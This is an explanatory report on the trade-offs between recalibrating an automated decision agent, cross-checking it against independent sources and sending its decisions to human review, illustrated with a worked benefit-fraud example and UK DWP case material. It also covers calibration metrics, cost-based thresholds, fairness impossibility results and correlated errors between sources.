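# Recalibrating an AI agent or sending its decisions to human review: the trade-offs in high-stakes automation

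## Three ways to correct an automated decision-maker

An AI agent is an AI system that takes or triggers actions rather than only giving advice. It may hold a welfare payment, reject a loan application or remove a comment from a website. Agents make mistakes, and where a mistake can seriously harm the person affected, the organisation operating the agent needs a way to prevent or catch it.

The operator has three main options. It can adjust the agent itself, for instance by recalibration, which changes the mapping from the system's raw score to a probability but adds no information about the case. It can cross-check an input or a conclusion against a second source before the agent acts. The second source is independent if its errors do not tend to occur in the same cases as the first source's. Or the operator can require human review, in which a person examines the machine's decision and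 has the power to change it.

The British benefits system combines all three. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) used 51 freedom-of-information requests to piece together how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks for fraud and error. The department cross-checks claimants' records against records that other bodies hold. It also scores claims for risk with machine-learning models, which it can adjust. Claims that either method flags go to at least one caseworker.

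### A worked example

Suppose an agent screens 10,000 benefit claims a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, and holds payment on every claim it flags. It therefore flags 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones (false positives), so 27% of its 670 flags are correct. It misses the other 20 fraudulent claims (false negatives) and pays them.

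Someone who knew only the 90% and the 5% would probably expect better. The explanation is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property being looked for, here 2%. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. In odds, the calculation is:

odds of fraud after a flag = (2 / 98) × (90 / 5) ≈ 0.37, or a probability of about 27%

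The second factor, 18, describes the agent. The first describes the claims that come in, and no adjustment to the agent alters it. The same agent gives very different results as the base rate moves:

| Frauds per 10,000 claims | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| 300 | 270 | 485 | 36% | 30 |
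| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 2,100 | 1,890 | 395 | 83% | 210 |

Real base rates cover most of this range. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates, from checks on a sample of claims, that 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are overpaid, compared with 3 in 100 for the disability benefit PIP and 2 in 100 for the State Pension. These figures include honest mistakes and official errors, so the rates for fraud alone are lower.

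A change in the base rate can also make an agent look as if it is failing. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) concerns a system that selects Housing Benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two in three of the high-risk claims reviewed were being paid wrongly, but over three years of live use the figure was one in three. The campaign group blames an underperforming algorithm and may be right, but the invented agent would show the same fall, without any change to the agent itself, if the base rate dropped from 10% to a little under 3%. Telling the two explanations apart requires the base rates for both periods.

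### Three faults

Bias is consistent error in one direction. If the agent's earnings data arrive a month late, for example, it will treat everyone who has just lost a job as still in work. These mistakes all lead it to hold payment, so they do not cancel out over many claims.

Misjudged confidence is a fault of calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% chance of fraud will turn out to be fraudulent. A poorly calibrated agent may still be right on average, because its errors can cancel out. For example, an agent that gives 95% where the true figure is 80%, and 5% where it is 20%, is overconfident at both ends. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini. They inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy from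 how often it handed cases to a person. The estimate averaged 80% and the actual accuracy 78%, but on particular sets of cases the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Good calibration is also not sufficient. If 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent, an agent that gave every claim a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which ones are fraudulent.

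Totals can look acceptable even when an agent has the third fault, unequal error rates between groups of people. If the 9,800 honest claims come equally from two groups, and the agent flags 2% of one group's claims and 8% of the other's, it wrongly flags 98 claims from the first group and 392 from the second. The total is still 490, but four-fifths of the wrongly held payments fall on one group.

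This fault can be hard to interpret in a working system, such as the model DWP uses to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals for checks more often than UK nationals, while reviewers refused the referred requests at an equivalent rate. Those equivalent rates do not show that the model treats both groups equally, because when the same share of referrals is wrong, the group referred more often has more wrong referrals per person. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. DWP judged it reasonable to keep the model running and decided to retrain it. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status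 and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The IMA, a watchdog for citizens' rights, looked into the nationality concerns and closed its file in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### Where the settings lie

An operator can adjust how an agent converts scores to probabilities, the threshold above or below which it acts, flags a case or escalates, and the base rate it assumes. Escalating, which the research literature also calls deferring, means handing a case to a person instead of acting on it. The assumed base rate can cause large errors. If developers had trained the example's agent on a pilot sample in which 10% of claims were fraudulent, it would give a flagged claim a 67% probability of fraud, when the correct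 figure in service is 27%. With agents built on language models, the operator can also change the written instructions. Further training goes deepest because it can change what the system picks up from a case, which a new mapping or threshold cannot.

Different faults in an agent can produce the same behaviour. In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, an agent estimates its chance of being right, acts if the estimate reaches a threshold and otherwise escalates. If the threshold is 75% and the estimates run 10 points too high, the agent acts on cases where its real chance of being right is 65%, as a well-calibrated agent would if its threshold were set too low. The operator can't tell from the number of escalations whether to correct the estimates or the threshold. In a language model, the threshold may not be a number that anyone has set. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had to infer it from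 behaviour, and it differed widely between models, including models of the same family.

A language model's sampling temperature is easy to mistake for a calibration setting. The model writes by drawing each next piece of text from a list of probabilities, and the temperature makes that list flatter or sharper. Temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration, uses the same formula, which raises every probability to a fixed power and then rescales them so that they sum to one. With a power of one half, a 90–10 split between two answers becomes 75–25, and the same answer remains the more likely one. But as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, calibrators fit the temperature to cases with known outcomes, whereas users of language models usually set it by hand to control the variety of the text. Lowering the sampling temperature makes an agent's answers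 more repeatable, but it does not make the outcomes the agent calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

Experiments support keeping the two apart. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven sampling temperatures on each of its models and reports that none matched the effect of further training. At the highest temperature, almost no outputs were valid. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes a possible exception, which is to fit the sampling temperature to questions with known answers by drawing many samples per question. The paper did not pursue this method in its experiments because the sampling cost too much.

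### Forms of human review

People can review an agent's decisions before it acts, while it acts or afterwards, and the timing determines what they can still change. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person's role to either a gate, where nothing happens until the person contributes, or a switch, where the system carries on unless the person interrupts it. They regard this as a difference in kind, whereas a well-known scale of automation puts "acts if the human approves" just one step below "acts unless the human vetoes in time". A practical consequence supports their view. If the reviewer is off sick, a system that needs approval stops, while one that only allows a veto keeps going.

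In its full form, the gate requires a person to approve every decision before the system acts on it. This takes a large staff. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 daily claims in the example takes about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 220 people.

Reviewing only flagged cases reduces this to 670 claims, 112 hours and about 15 people, but reviewers never see the 20 missed frauds. DWP uses this approach for advances. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee decides on each request that the model rates as high risk, without seeing the score or knowing that a model made the referral. The department mixes in control cases to guard against human bias, and a random sample of this kind can also reveal frauds that the model would have passed. DWP says that there is no automated decision-making, but the same document refers to requests "approved automatically",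 so the claim fits refusals better than approvals.

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent and can stop or override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must have the relevant cues, notice them and read them correctly. The agent in the example settles a claim about every three seconds over an eight-hour day, too fast for anyone to examine each claim.

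In an audit, reviewers examine a batch of past decisions, perhaps weekly. This is too late to correct those decisions unless the operator holds them back until the audit is over, but it can lead to a new threshold or to retraining. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month workplace study of this kind of periodic review. Unlike the other methods, an appeal starts with the affected person. In the example, 490 honest claimants a day have a reason to appeal. No one appeals against the 20 fraudulent claims that the agent paid, so an operator can learn about false positives from appeals but almost nothing about false negatives.

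On this view, adjusting the agent is a kind of oversight. Baum and Laux count setting limits and parameters in advance as oversight, and Gaube and colleagues place recalibration and retraining in a "systemic" layer, alongside the real-time correction of single outputs. The person who moves a threshold also exercises judgement, but over all future claims at once and without seeing any of them.

How useful a review is depends on the reviewer's situation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off, and warns that approval of every output tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, also makes review less substantive. Some agents ask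 their own users for approval, so the users have to oversee the work while trying to get it done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this double role.

### The question, and the evidence on it

The three corrections differ in how much they delay a claim. A new mapping or threshold takes time to prepare but adds no delay to individual claims. A cross-check takes as long as the second source needs to respond, which may be a second for a database and a week for an employer. Human review adds the reviewer's minutes and the wait in the queue. For advances that reviewers went on to approve, DWP reports a median delay of one day compared with automatic approval. Even a day can matter to these applicants, who ask for an advance because they cannot wait for their first payment.

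Theory can show what follows if certain conditions hold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a single threshold minimises expected cost when the agent's estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they find that most models they tested don't meet this condition. Such a proof gives an operator a target but little information about how far a given agent is from it. Experiments can establish causes, because the researcher changes one thing at a time and usually knows the right answer. But participants seldom have much to lose, and *LAAF* notes that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions.

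Field studies involve real stakes but often lack a reliable record of which decisions were correct. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control group, but it counts a flag as correct when a reviewer refused the payment, so reviewers' errors affect the score. Counts of reversals are even harder to interpret. Currie and Spring cite a parliamentary answer reporting that 7,221 of 177,638 suspended claims, or 4%, had been reinstated. That figure can't be taken as the rate of wrongful suspension, because a wrongly suspended claimant may have given up or still be waiting.

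Accident investigations and public inquiries can reconstruct a single failure in detail, including what the reviewers knew and how much time they had. They start with cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked.

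## Recalibrating scores and thresholds: the theory

Before adjusting an agent, its operator needs to know how far the stated probabilities are from the truth. The operator takes past cases with known outcomes, groups those to which the agent gave similar probabilities, and compares the average stated probability in each group with the share of cases that had the property. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

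### Measuring calibration

Suppose the benefit-claims agent gives only three scores, and that its developers trained it on the pilot sample with 10% fraud. In service, where the base rate is 2%, a day's claims look like this:

| Stated probability of fraud | Claims | Frauds among them | Observed frequency | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 9,330 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 35.7% | 432 | 40 | 9.3% | 26.4 |
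| 88.6% | 238 | 140 | 58.8% | 29.8 |

The agent flags every claim that scores 35.7% or more, which produces the 670 flags of the earlier example, 180 of them correct.

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = (9,330 × 1.0 + 432 × 26.4 + 238 × 29.8) / 10,000 ≈ 2.8 points

That looks reassuring only because 93% of the claims are in the lowest band, where the gap is small. Among the claims that the agent flags, the average gap is 28 points. For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest also looking at the largest gap, which is 29.8 points here. They also warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many cases each point represents.

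Most agents give many different scores, so the operator has to sort them into bins. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, if 68 of 100 claims scored at 62% are fraudulent, and 62 of 100 claims scored at 68% are fraudulent, both scores are off by six points. But a bin from 60% to 70% containing all 200 claims has an average score and a fraud rate of 65%, so its gap is zero. The result also depends on the number of bins, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports that no default suits every setting.

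Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy, however large the sample, without assumptions about the data. The true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring scores, and a sample may hold only one case at any exact score. They propose sorting the cases by score, multiplying each case's error by its neighbour's, and averaging the products. Chance errors cancel out, while neighbours that err in the same direction push the average up. On average, this measure never exceeds the squared form of the true calibration error, but it can miss errors that change direction from one score to the next.

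More important in practice, ECE gives a perfect score to the useless agent that rates every claim at 2%. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 prediction methods on a measure related to ECE, and a baseline that gives every case the same probability had the best average rank. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, therefore recommend judging a recalibration by how much it improves a proper scoring rule, a measure on which the true probabilities get the best expected result. One such rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. In the example, the original scores get 0.0166, scores corrected to the observed frequencies get 0.0114, and a constant 2% gets 0.0196. ECE is zero for both the corrected scores and the constant 2%.

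### Correcting the scores

All the standard methods learn a map from old scores to new ones, using cases with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers. Written in odds, it is:

new odds = B × (old odds)^A

A stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, and B moves all of them up or down. The operator chooses the values that make the known outcomes most probable. Temperature scaling is the same formula with B fixed at 1, so for a yes-or-no question it leaves a score of 50% unchanged and moves all other scores either towards 50% or away from it. It can't correct the example agent's scores of 35.7% and 88.6%, which both need to come down. Platt scaling can lower both, using A = 1 and B = 0.18.

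Isotonic regression assumes only that the new score should never fall as the old one rises. If 30% of the claims scored at 60% are fraudulent, but only 20% of those scored at 70%, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined fraud rate. The new scores therefore rise in steps. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Platt scaling suits S-shaped distortions, while isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of cases but is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

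The best method depends on the model. Guo and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer network sorting images into 100 categories, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and confirmed that recalibration helps image classifiers. On older models for tabular data, such as the data in a benefits file, the best methods did only slightly better than leaving the scores alone. Methods that fit a smooth curve did better overall than those that fit a staircase, which often improved ECE but worsened the Brier score. Their experiments did not cover language models, whose calibration varies widely between tasks.

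Manokhin and Grønhaug report less encouraging results for tabular data. Platt scaling improved the log-loss, another proper scoring rule, in only 49.8% of their tests, while beta calibration, a related method, improved it in 67.1%. Both Platt scaling and isotonic regression could make strong modern models worse. Part of the harm may come from setting cases aside for recalibration, which leaves the model fewer to learn from.

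*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models on a dataset of telephone customers, and that temperature scaling failed. Developers of such models often give the rare outcome extra weight in training, and the paper attributes the failure to this weighting, which pushes scores towards two extremes. Extra weight also acts much like a higher base rate, so correcting for it requires a downward shift that temperature scaling does not provide. One dataset is not enough to overturn the larger comparisons, but the result shows why operators should test a method on their own agent.

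Such a test needs further labelled cases. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that keeps the old scores unless new cases give strong evidence for a new map, and limits the chance of adopting a map that does not reduce the squared error. In 47,400 replays with language-model data, the rule adopted a map with lower error on the test cases 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conservative rule. An operator with few labelled cases may therefore have to forgo a real improvement.

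### Why remapping adds no information

Correcting the three scores in the example makes them much more accurate as probabilities but keeps the claims in the same order. Any strictly increasing map, meaning one that always gives a higher new score to a higher old score, preserves the order. The AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates fraudulent from honest claims, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A strictly increasing map doesn't change the outcome of any such comparison, so the AUC stays the same. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof and concludes that poor ranking calls for new inputs or a different model.

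Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that any threshold on the recalibrated scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the original scores. In the example, a threshold of 20% on the recalibrated scores corresponds to one of about 58% on the original scores. Any combination of false positives and false negatives that an operator can get by recalibrating is therefore also available by moving the threshold on the original scores. Isotonic regression can even remove some combinations, because its steps give the same score to cases that had different original scores.

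Dey and colleagues divide an agent's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise in the outcomes + information the score hides + error in the mapping

Recalibration reduces only the last part. In their illustration, a language model gives every answer a confidence of 90%, but only 80% of the answers are correct. The rest all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 80% reduces the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the model perfectly calibrated. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information, since anyone who looked at the units could predict every failure.

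### Correcting for a changed base rate

The error in the example has a known cause, the pilot sample with its 10% of fraud, and the operator can correct it without waiting for new outcomes. In the earlier odds calculation, the first factor, known as the prior odds, came from the base rate. If nothing else has changed, only that factor needs replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

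Developers often train on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases because real frauds are rare. The old prior odds are then 1. If 2% of real cases are fraudulent, the new prior odds are 2/98, or about 0.02. A score of 0.5 then means a 2% probability of fraud, a score of 0.9 means 16%, and a score of 0.99 means 67%.

For the agent trained on the pilot sample, the ratio is (2/98) / (10/90), or about 0.18. Multiplying the odds by this ratio turns the agent's scores of 1.2%, 35.7% and 88.6% into 0.2%, 9.3% and 58.8%, the frequencies observed in service. This is Platt scaling with A = 1 and B calculated from the two base rates instead of fitted to outcomes.

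The correction is this exact only because the mix of fraudulent and honest claims has changed while each kind still looks as it did before. *Shift Happens* (2021) states this condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic model during an outbreak, when more patients have the disease and the model's results should change accordingly. If the symptoms changed as well, the formula would no longer be enough.

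The formula also does not remove errors that were already in the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction, though its effect on the probability may grow or shrink. For example, an agent that doubles the odds turns a true 50% into 67%, and after the correction to a 2% base rate it turns a true 2% into 4%. The error falls from 17 percentage points to 2, but it doubles the expected number of frauds.

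The operator also has to find out the new base rate, most directly by checking a random sample of claims. If the agent's error rates are known, the share of claims it flags also gives an estimate. The example's agent flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest claims, so if it flags 6.7% of all claims, the base rate must be (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. If it began to flag 7.55%, the same calculation would give 3%. This estimate too fails if the claims themselves have changed, because the 90% and 5% rates may no longer hold.

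### Setting the threshold by cost

With reliable probabilities, an operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Charles Elkan set out the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, w the cost of wrongly holding an honest payment, and m the cost of missing a fraud. Holding the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, and paying has an expected cost of p × m. Holding is cheaper when:

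p > w / (w + m)

If a missed fraud costs four times as much as a wrongly held payment, the agent should hold any payment with a fraud probability above 20%. If the two cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Some costs arise even when the decision is right, such as the staff time spent on a correct flag, so w and m stand for the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because p already reflects it.

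The costs can differ between cases. If wrongly holding a payment costs £50 and missing a fraud costs the amount paid out, the threshold is 20% for a £200 payment and 5% for a £950 payment.

In the claims example, the operator could raise the threshold so that the agent flags only the top band. It would then flag 70% of the frauds and 1% of the honest claims:

| | Current threshold | Raised threshold |
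|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 490 | 98 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 59% |
| Total cost if a missed fraud costs 4 wrong holds | 570 | 338 |
| Total cost if a missed fraud costs 20 wrong holds | 890 | 1,298 |

Each day, the higher threshold spares 392 honest claimants a wrongly held payment but lets 40 more frauds through. It is the better choice as long as a missed fraud costs less than 9.8 times (392/40) as much as a wrongly held payment. UK police forces have faced the same kind of choice over the threshold of a face-search system.

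The example also shows why calibration matters even though it does not change the ranking. With a cost ratio of four, the threshold is 20%. The agent's original scores put claims in the middle band at 35.7%, so the agent flags them. Correcting the scores lowers that figure to the real probability of 9.3%, and the claims are no longer flagged. Without the correction, the agent would hold 392 honest payments that the operator's costs do not justify holding.

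Elkan's rule does not show how to find w and m. The operator can read the cost of a missed fraud from its accounts, but the cost of a wrongly held payment falls mostly on the claimant, who may be unable to pay rent. An operator that counts only its own costs will underestimate w and set the threshold too low. Handing the case to a person is a third option, with its own cost and threshold.

### Different thresholds for different groups

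A single threshold can still produce unequal error rates, possibly because the scores mean different things in different groups. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases, which can range from one group for all cases to a separate group for each case. Suppose claims scored at 30% come equally from two groups, and 20% are fraudulent in the first group and 40% in the second. The scores are calibrated overall but too high for the first group and too low for the second. The operator can fit a separate recalibration map for each group, then apply one threshold to the corrected probabilities. With a threshold of 25%, the agent would pay these claims in the first group and hold them in the second. This has the same effect as using a different threshold for each group on the original scores.

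Hardt, Price and Srebro went further in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), where they chose thresholds to equalise the error rates themselves. Their "equalised odds" condition requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate each to be the same in every group. A weaker condition, "equal opportunity", covers only people who merit the favourable outcome. In the benefits example, this would give honest claimants in every group the same chance of prompt payment.

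The method needs only the scores, the outcomes and each person's group, so it works without retraining. For each group, the operator lists the pairs of error rates that different thresholds produce, then looks for a pair that all groups can reach. To reach error rates between those that two thresholds produce, the agent can flag a random share of the people whose scores fall between the thresholds, for example half, instead of all or none of them.

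If the agent ranks cases better in one group than in another, the operator has to make decisions in the better-ranked group less accurate to equalise both error rates, perhaps by deciding some cases by lottery. Changing the threshold cannot improve the ranking in the other group, because that would take more information. The operator may also treat two people with the same probability of fraud differently because of their group, which discrimination law may not allow.

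### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Even with complete freedom to choose thresholds, an operator can't usually equalise everything. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that links four quantities. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest cases that the agent flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of frauds that it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, and p now stands for the group's base rate:

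FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. Say two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and an agent has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group, the agent correctly flags 400 of the 500 people who have the property. These make up 80% of its flags, so it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the property, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it correctly flags 160 of 200 people, so it wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a rate of 5%. People without the property are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

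The operator could bring the first group's rate down to 5% and keep the PPV at 0.8, but by the identity, the agent would then miss 80% of the cases it should find in that group (its FNR). Where the property is rare, even small differences in base rate matter. With the claims agent's current PPV of 27% and FNR of 10%, base rates of 2% and 3% give false positive rates of 5% and 7.6%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the property, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction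 is nearly perfect. Chouldechova's identity holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, so it would still apply if a caseworker replaced the agent.

People still disagree about which measure to give up. The argument became prominent in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

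Supporters of equal false positive rates argue that people who have done nothing wrong should face the same risk of being treated as if they had, whatever others in their group do. Others favour equal predictive value because officials have to act on a score, and it will mislead them if it means different things in different groups. They add that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ even if the operator applies the same standard to everyone. Critics reply that the base rates may be distorted. An arrest record, for example, reflects where the police patrol as well as who commits offences. The theorems rule out a promise to equalise every measure at once, but they do not settle these disagreements.

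DWP's advances model shows the difficulty in practice. Reviewers refused an equivalent share of the referrals of UK and non-UK nationals. If they were right to do so, the PPV was about equal for the two groups. Since the model referred non-UK nationals more often, either the base rate must have been higher among them, or the model must have caught a larger share of the fraud among them and missed a larger share among UK nationals. Referral and refusal figures cannot show which explanation is right, but checks on a random sample of unreferred requests from each group could.

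### What adjustment cannot repair

Every method described here treats the recorded outcomes as true. Suppose reviewers examine the 670 flagged claims and refuse 90% of the fraudulent ones but also 10% of the honest ones. They refuse 211 claims, or 31%, when only 27% are fraudulent. An operator who recalibrates on these records gets an agent that predicts refusals instead of fraud. If the wrong refusals fall mainly on one group, the new scores reproduce that bias, and a calibration check against the same records will not detect it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts Platt and temperature scaling to imperfect labels by changing the fitting objective. This correction requires knowing how the labels go wrong. An operator who knew the 90% and 10% rates could work back to 27%, but reviewers' error rates are rarely known.

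Recalibration cannot supply missing information. When earnings data arrive late, a claimant who has just lost a job can look the same as one who is still working. Recalibration can give both the right average probability, but that probability is wrong for each of them. Telling them apart requires a newer record or checking with the employer.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrating each step of a multi-step task does not calibrate the agent's confidence in the whole task. In their counterexample, each of two steps succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly gives each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives 25% for the task. But the true figure is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. The separate probabilities do not show how the errors are related, so the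 operator has to compare predictions with the outcomes of whole tasks. The operator also has to do this separately for early and late stages, because in the paper's experiments, pooling them hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

Recalibrating for new kinds of case is harder still. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used for recalibration and those the agent meets later come from the same distribution. A new type of claim will still receive a score, but the map that produces it was built from other claims. Dey and colleagues try to adapt the map with a second model that predicts which answers in the new setting are correct. They prove that this works if the second model's errors average out at each score, and that no remapping can be guaranteed to work if they don't. The operator cannot tell whether the errors average out without outcomes from the new setting.

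Even a good adjustment goes out of date as the base rate moves or fraudsters learn what the agent looks for, and a higher threshold can make this harder to notice. In the example, reviewers now see 238 claims a day instead of 670, so the operator no longer learns what happens in the middle band. If the number of frauds there doubled from 40 to 80 a day, the flagged claims might look the same. A random check of 500 paid claims would find about three frauds before the increase and five after it, which could easily be chance. Checking 100 claims from the middle band would be more informative because it would find about 9 frauds before and 19 after.

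## Cross-checking against independent sources: the theory

A cross-check can give an agent new information about the individual case, which recalibration cannot. The value of a second source depends on how often it is right and whether it is wrong in the same cases as the agent.

### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose the claims agent consults a second source about every claim it flags, and the source confirms 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. A flagged claim is then eight times as likely to get a confirmation if it is fraudulent as if it is honest. This ratio, 80/10, is the likelihood ratio of a confirmation. The agent's own flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90/5), the second factor in the earlier odds calculation. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, each ratio multiplies the odds:

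odds of fraud after a confirmed flag = (2 / 98) × 18 × 8 ≈ 2.9, or a probability of about 75%

Counting claims gives the same answer. The source confirms 144 of the 180 correct flags and 49 of the 490 wrong ones, so 144 of the 193 confirmed flags are correct. If the source fails to confirm a flag, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, or 0.22, which lowers the probability of fraud from 27% to 7.5%.

If the agent holds payment only on confirmed flags, 441 fewer honest claimants a day have a payment wrongly held. But the agent also pays 36 fraudulent claims that it had correctly flagged, so it now misses 56 frauds, including the 20 it never flagged. In the earlier example, raising the threshold left 98 wrong flags and 60 missed frauds. The cross-check does better on both counts because it can separate claims that the agent scores the same.

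Doctors combine diagnostic tests in this way, and *Likelihood ratios* gives the formula for any number of tests. *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction* uses the formula to estimate whether a child's diarrhoea is viral, and its derivation shows that the multiplication requires conditional independence. For the claims agent, this means that among fraudulent claims, knowing the agent's result must not help predict the second source's result, and the same must hold among honest claims. Two good sources will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

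### When the sources share errors

Now suppose that half of the wrong flags, 245 a day, rest on a faulty earnings record that the second source also uses. The second source then confirms all 245 of these and 10% of the other 245, so about 270 wrong flags remain instead of 49. The system still misses 56 frauds, but only 35% of confirmed flags are right, and the likelihood ratio of a confirmation falls from 8 to about 1.5.

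The operator would probably do better to raise the threshold. The flawed cross-check catches four more frauds a day than a higher threshold would, but wrongly holds 172 more payments. An operator unaware of the shared record would also estimate a 75% probability of fraud after a confirmation, so the cross-check would make the agent overconfident.

The separate error rates of two sources do not show how much their errors overlap. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, uses formulas that add a covariance term to the product of the two rates. For the claims agent, the formula is:

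share of honest claims that both sources flag = (5% × 10%) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) points to limits that hold for any relationship between the sources. Here, the two could agree on anywhere from none to all of the agent's 490 wrong flags.

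When two sources' errors coincide, the second helps the operator least on the cases the first gets wrong. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the second test then detects a smaller share of the cases that the first one missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If a repeat test had made independent errors, the two together would be expected to detect 99%, but the repeat missed the same cancer and detection stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but results also overlapped among the 1,299 patients without cancer: 86% were negative both times, compared with the 81% that independence predicts. The overlap therefore reduced both the benefit of repeating the test and the false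 alarms that repeating it added.

An operator can test for shared errors on cases where the truth is known, as *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes. If the claims sources were independent, a full investigation of 100 confirmed flags should find about 75 frauds. Finding 35 would be strong evidence that the sources share a fault.

### Checking an input or a conclusion

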